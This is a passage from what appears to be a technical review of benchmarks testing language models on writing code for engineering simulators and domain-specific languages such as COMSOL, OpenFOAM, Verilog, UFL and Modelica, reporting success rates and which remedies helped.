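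The checks also flagged only three of the 15 starting programs, although all 15 were wrong. For seven of the tasks, the researchers had first tested the checks by planting seven errors. The checks caught all seven, but then caught only one of the seven real faulty programs. Checks that find planted errors may therefore still miss the errors that models make.

In two of the three tasks where agents with the ready-made checks did better, the starting program already passed every check. One of these was a simulation of molecules, which both agents with the checks repaired and both agents without them failed to repair. The successful agents used their own Python code to find the faults, which were in the pressure calculation and the handling of particles that cross the edge of the simulated box. Seeing the program pass the checks may have led them to look elsewhere, but with two attempts per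 group, the difference could also be luck.

How the agents got the checks made little difference. On eight of the tasks, agents repaired 13 of 16 programs with the written rules, 14 when they also received one report at the start, and 15 with either the source code of the checks or the ready-made command.

The main practical benefit of ready-made checks may be that the model generates less text. On a separate set of tasks with differential equations, the checks reduced generated text by 31 per cent, and success was almost the same (24 of 24 against 23 of 24). On the 15 SciCode tasks, the reduction was only about 5 per cent, and running the checks nearly doubled the processor time. Ning and colleagues did not record how long the checks took to write.

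### Agents that operate the simulator

An agent that runs the engineering tool can get feedback after every change. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite-element program, on 15 problems with a known numerical answer, such as the temperature at a certain point.

The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 20 drafts for each problem and then corrected the best ones over 20 steps. COMSOL returned a response to every line of code, and the agent could also look up valid names and search 768 code examples with explanations. Once more than 90 per cent of the lines ran, a second model checked for mistakes that COMSOL could not report, such as wrong units, and compared the result with its own rough estimate.

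On average, 88 per cent of the lines ran, up from 62 per cent when the model had one attempt and a list of valid names. But the agent produced a value that looked like a real answer for only two of the 15 problems, and only one of those was within 10 per cent of the correct result. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C and the agent's was 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default, so the agent had probably not solved that problem either. Wu and colleagues' test for pandapower scripts, which changed the grid to see whether the printed value changed too, would probably catch this kind of error, because a default temperature stays the same when the heat supply changes.

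Step-by-step instructions did not consistently help the model. They used names from COMSOL's menus, such as "Heat Transfer in Solids", whose API name is `HeatTransfer`, and Mudur and colleagues suspect that the model copied the menu names into its code. With a list of the valid names, the share of physics interfaces in the code that were real rose from 54 to 100 per cent when the prompt described the problem, and from 38 to 85 per cent when it gave the instructions.

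The researchers also let an agent solve the problems in ordinary Python, without COMSOL. It produced a plausible value for 11 of the 15, but only four were within 10 per cent of the correct answer, because the agent had to write the equations and the solver itself.

Shi and Zhang gave the same 15 problems to four newer general-purpose coding agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each solved five, and agents running on DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5-Plus each solved three. Shi and Zhang also list five for the original FEABench agent, which contradicts the FEABench results. By the original count, the newer agents clearly improved, but even the best ones failed on two thirds of the problems.

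The same study shows how much repeated attempts can help with another tool, OpenFOAM. The researchers counted how many of the 110 OpenFOAM tasks in their tutorial test Claude Code solved within a given number of calls to the program.

| Maximum calls to OpenFOAM | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 79 (72%) |
| 3 | 85 (77%) |
| 5 | 99 (90%) |
| 10 | 106 (96%) |

Most tasks need at least two calls, one to create the mesh and one to solve the equations. Some of the later gain comes from complex tasks that need extra preparation steps, so not all of it is repair. Solutions had to match a reference, so producing files that ran was not enough. The agent solved 106 tasks whether or not it was told to review its files before starting the solver.

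The surrounding program can also control when repair stops. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for the simulator Ansys in which this program sets the maximum number of attempts. The model cannot raise that maximum, which limits the resources used for repair.

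## Eighteen specialised languages compared

The experiments so far each tested one or a few tools and used different models and criteria for a correct script, so their success rates can't show whether one tool is harder for models than another. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues gave the same seven models tasks in 18 domain-specific languages under the same conditions, then looked for properties of the languages that might explain the results.

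### Choosing the languages and the tests

The researchers started from 13,045 papers about domain-specific languages. A language model helped label the papers, a clustering program grouped the labels, and four graduate students reviewed and rearranged the groups into 18 fields. For each field, the researchers picked one language that is central to the field, supports varied tasks, has public resources and a program that can check the output, and does not duplicate another choice. These criteria rule out closed tools such as Abaqus and Innovus, so the benchmark probably misses some of the hardest cases.

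The researchers reused existing benchmarks for twelve of the languages. For Structured Text and SysML v2, a language for describing the design of large systems, they kept existing tasks but wrote new tests. For the other four (GDScript, Verilog-A, UFL and Nextflow), they created both the tasks and the tests.

Each language has a syntax check, run by its own parser, compiler or similar program, and a test of meaning that depends on the field. The table shows the test of meaning for nine of the languages. Its last column gives the average share of correct scripts across the seven models. Some of these averages are calculated from the models' separate scores.

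| Language and use | Accepted if | Correct if | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDScript, computer games | The Godot game engine's preliminary check passes | It passes a test while running | 47% |
| Verilog, digital circuits | Icarus Verilog compiles it | The simulated circuit passes a testbench | 42% |
| Dafny, programs with proofs | Dafny can interpret it | Dafny proves that it meets its specification | 22% |
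| Structured Text, industrial controllers | A compiler accepts it | Its interface and properties match the task | 20% |
| Verilog-A, analogue circuits | The OpenVAF compiler accepts it | It behaves correctly in a circuit simulator | 5% |
| Behavior Tree XML, robots | A standard robotics library accepts it | Its structure and data flow match the task | 0.7% |
| UFL, finite-element equations | Python and UFL accept it | Its equation is equivalent to the reference | 0% |
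| OpenQASM 3, quantum computers | A parser accepts it | The circuit passes its checks | 0% |
| Nextflow, data pipelines in biology | A trial run with dummy steps succeeds | Its modules and data flow match the task | 0% |

The other nine are Lean (mathematical proofs), Solidity (contracts on a blockchain), Cypher (graph databases), Terraform (cloud infrastructure), SysML v2, Vega-Lite (charts), LaTeX (documents), jq (data files) and SMILES (molecules).

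Across all 126 combinations of language and model, the syntax checks accepted 31.37 per cent of scripts on average, but only 11.64 per cent were correct. Nearly two thirds of the accepted scripts therefore failed the semantic check. In half of the languages, the models averaged about 5 per cent correct scripts or less.

Languages with similar scores can fail at different stages. Almost no UFL or OpenQASM 3 scripts passed the syntax check, while many Nextflow and Behavior Tree XML scripts passed the checks but did not do the task. A behaviour tree arranges a robot's conditions and actions, and their order determines what the robot does next. A file with the right conditions and actions in the wrong order still loads without an error, just as misordered controller and LAMMPS scripts still run.

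### Is it the language or the model?

Variance decomposition splits the variation in a table of scores into a part associated with the rows, a part associated with the columns and a remainder. Suppose two models score 50 and 40 per cent in one language and 10 and 0 per cent in another, so the overall average is 25. The language averages are 45 and 5, each 20 points from 25, and the model averages are 30 and 20, each 5 points from 25. Squaring these distances and counting them once for each of the four scores gives 4 × 20² = 1,600 for language and 4 × 5² = 100 for model. The squared distances of the four scores from 25 add up to 1,700, so language accounts for 94 per cent of the variation and model for 6 per cent. The remainder is zero here because the first model is 10 points better in both languages. In real data, the remainder includes cases where a model is unusually good or bad in one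 language.

Zhou and colleagues attribute 76.99 per cent of the variation in correctness to the language and 7.86 per cent to the model, with 15.15 per cent remaining. The model's share is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 23 per cent. The result barely changed when the researchers left out the four languages with fewer than 50 tasks, or kept only the 11 languages whose tests run the script or check it in full.

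The ranking of the models also varied by language. On Dafny, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters solved 41 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as the version with 32 billion.

The 77 per cent explained by language cannot be separated from the effect of the tasks and tests, because each language came with its own. GDScript may lead partly because its 30 tasks draw on a public beginners' course. The choice of tasks can have a large effect even within one language. In *VHDLSuite* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max solved 87 per cent of the tasks in VerilogEval, the collection that *DSL-Bench* uses for Verilog, but only 55 per cent of those in RTLLM, another Verilog collection.

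A fairer comparison uses the same tasks in every language. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on the same 202 circuit designs in six hardware languages. Designs that failed a simulation got up to two rounds of repair. The table gives the share of all 202 tasks that each model solved, calculated from the published counts.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
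|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| VHDL | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| Chisel | 52% | 51% | 56% |
| Bluespec | 54% | 62% | 43% |
| PyMTL3 | 46% | 27% | 55% |
| C, converted to a circuit | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Verilog is clearly the easiest language for the models, and the researchers conclude that the choice of language matters more than the choice of model. They report that in every language except C, the best model scored less than 1.25 times as high as the worst, but this comparison leaves out designs that never compiled. Counting all tasks, GPT-5.4 solved twice as many as Gemini in PyMTL3, which is based on Python.

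The results for C are a poor measure of the models' ability. The models nearly always wrote valid C, and the conversion tool turned it into circuits, but those circuits use start and finish signals that the standard tests do not.

### What stronger models change

The main limitation of *DSL-Bench* is its choice of models. Five of the seven have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two are the large open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Zhou and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because of their cost and because vendors change them. The choice of models also affects the decomposition, because when every model scores zero, as in UFL, the calculation assigns the whole result to the language.

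Models differ widely on such tasks. DOLFINx is a finite-element library in which users write equations in UFL. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 solved 4 per cent of the DOLFINx problems in one attempt, GPT-5.4 solved 46 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 54 per cent. Solutions had to run, be accurate and be fast. With two further attempts and feedback on what had failed, GPT-5.4 reached 60 per cent.

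Results for Lean have changed even more. *DSL-Bench* cites PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics contest, among its sources for Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 ranking in which GPT-5 with ten rounds of tool use had solved 28 of the problems and the best specialised system had solved 668. By September, several systems had solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

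Access to tools also matters. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) tested models on deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, whose programs are long strings of a few symbols. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript but only 0 to 11 per cent in the awkward languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested six agents on four of these languages and let them run their code. Their average scores ranged from 11 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code.

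When the variance decomposition is applied to the published scores of these six agents, the model accounts for about 66 per cent of the variance and the language for 20 per cent, whereas the language had the larger share in *DSL-Bench*. The shares therefore depend on the models, languages and working conditions tested, and an engineer can't use them as a general guide to whether to change the model or the tool.

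A language missing from public data remains hard even for commercial models. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested Salesforce's AgentScript, which companies use to define customer-service agents. With one attempt per task and no tools, five models solved between 14 and 25 per cent of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, and GPT-5.5 solved 20 per cent. No model could write a working agent from a description alone, and all the successes came from repairing or improving an existing program. When Opus could compile and run its own code, it solved 33 per cent.

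### Four properties of a language

Zhou and colleagues scored each language on four properties and compared the scores with the models' results:

- **Knowledge demand** measures how much specialised terminology and how many tool-specific names a language uses.
- **Syntax familiarity** measures how closely the language resembles common programming, query, configuration and markup languages.
- **Harness complexity** measures how much surrounding code and software a script needs before it can run.
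- **Release year** stands in for how new and unstable the language is.

Knowledge demand had the strongest correlation with correctness, at −0.508, meaning that languages with a higher knowledge demand tended to have fewer correct scripts. The square of the correlation is 0.26, so a straight line fitted to the 18 languages would account for about a quarter of the variation in their average correctness.

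With only 18 languages, the true correlation is uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.770, which is strong, to −0.006, which is almost nothing. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 3 per cent of the time. That would normally count as significant, but the researchers tested four properties, and a strict correction for this requires a probability below 1.25 per cent.

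Testing more languages would narrow the interval but would not show that specialised vocabulary causes the failures, because languages with a lot of it may also have fewer public examples, poorer documentation or harder tasks. None of the four properties directly measures how often a language appears in a model's training data, which was the main explanation for invented function names in cloud libraries. Knowledge demand can't explain the results for Behavior Tree XML, which scores low on that property, yet models write almost no correct scripts in it.

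A language's resemblance to a familiar one was a poor guide to how well the models would write it. Verilog and Verilog-A share much of their notation, but Verilog describes digital logic that changes in steps, while Verilog-A describes voltages and currents that change continuously. The models averaged 42 per cent on Verilog and 5 per cent on Verilog-A. Models can also confuse versions of the same language, and when asked for SysML v2 they often wrote fragments in the style of version 1.

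The researchers also built a program that predicts the risks of a new language from the most similar ones in the benchmark. When they tested it on each language in turn, its estimate of the share of correct code was off by 11.78 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other 17 languages would be off by about 12 points, so the four properties improve the prediction very little.

### Which remedies worked where

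Zhou and colleagues added instructions for each language, rules for the output format and worked examples to the prompts. This raised correctness by an average of 2.42 percentage points across the 18 languages, with gains in 12 and losses in six. The researchers suspect that telling the model to act as an expert, or showing it examples, can conflict with a strict output format.

They tested combinations of retrieval and repair on five languages that are hard for different reasons: SysML v2, Verilog-A, UFL, Behavior Tree XML and Terraform.

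| Method | Average gain in correct scripts |
|---|---|
| Repair using the evaluator's feedback | 3.83 points |
| Repair using feedback and retrieved passages | 7.37 points |
| Retrieval before writing | 8.02 points |
| Retrieval before writing, then repair using both | 16.29 points |

Feedback alone produced the smallest gains, much as error messages alone did little to improve pandapower scripts. Retrieval alone helped least with structure and intent. In Behavior Tree XML, retrieved examples made the files look right but did not put the robot's actions in the right order. In Terraform, they improved the syntax for servers and storage, but the scripts still did not make those resources do what the user requested.

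The combined method stayed ahead whichever of the five languages the researchers left out, and larger models gained more from it. The average gain of 16.29 points may not apply to the other languages, because these five were selected for their difficulty. The feedback came from the benchmark's own evaluator. The researchers describe repairing "task-specific failures", which suggests that the evaluator reported whether the code did what the task required. If so, an engineer without such an evaluator could not count on the full gain, as with the notices of wrong values in the pandapower experiments.

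The form of the guidance can matter as much as its content. In *AgentScript-Eval*, a package of instructions lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 33 to 14 per cent. The researchers then rewrote one of the instruction files, cutting the part that the agent reads first from 830 lines to 461 and moving the rest into reference files, and the success rate rose to 37 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strongest agents' strategy. With a small library of helper code that implemented the strategy, it solved 64.

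Training is another remedy, and it worked well for OpenQASM 3, where all seven models in *DSL-Bench* scored zero. In *QASM-Eval*, Fu, Jiang and Chen (2026) trained two Llama 3 models on more than 4,000 generated examples. The models' success rates on new tasks rose by 37 to 45 percentage points, and the larger model reached 61 per cent. These tasks were easier than those in *DSL-Bench* in one respect, since the models filled a gap in an otherwise complete program.

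### Water networks in Python and Modelica

*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* compares two engineering tools more directly. WNTR is a Python library for simulating water networks, and Modelica is a language in which an engineer connects components such as pumps and tanks, each described by equations. Ten models, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote functions that turn a neutral description of a fluid system into code for each tool.

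The researchers first checked whether each function ran on dummy input. They then simulated whole systems and counted a component as correct if its pressures and flows stayed within about 5 per cent of a reference. The table shows results for two of the models, each tested first with a single request that included the tool's source code, then as an agent that had to keep correcting the code until it ran.

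| Model and method | WNTR: functions that ran | WNTR: correct components | Modelica: functions that ran | Modelica: correct components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, single request | 83% | 12.5% | 87% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, agent | 94% | 37.5% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, single request | 89% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent | 94% | 6% | 85% | 0% |

Models wrote runnable WNTR code fairly reliably, but most of the simulations were wrong. Modelica was harder for most models, though the best one wrote runnable functions about equally often in both. None of the ten models produced a correct Modelica simulation, with or without extra documentation. The agent checked only whether the code ran, so it fixed imports and brackets but did not correct the physics.

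The researchers also varied the information about the tool in the prompt. They gave the model nothing, the documentation, a list of function signatures, the full source code, or a short selection of code picked by hand. The selection for WNTR had about 6,200 words, compared with 32,200 for the documentation and 84,800 for the full code. Functions ran most often with the selection for both tools. On Modelica, GLM-5.1's functions ran 49 per cent of the time with the selection and 36 per cent with the documentation. In pandapower, selective documentation had a similar advantage over long retrieved passages. However, a person who knew the answer chose the hand-picked code, so its results show what a near-perfect search could achieve.

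The researchers attribute the gap between the tools to the models' familiarity with Python, but part of it may come from the task. The neutral description uses only the word "valve" for a component. Modelica's standard library has several kinds of valve, so even a model that knew Modelica perfectly would have to guess which one the reference uses.
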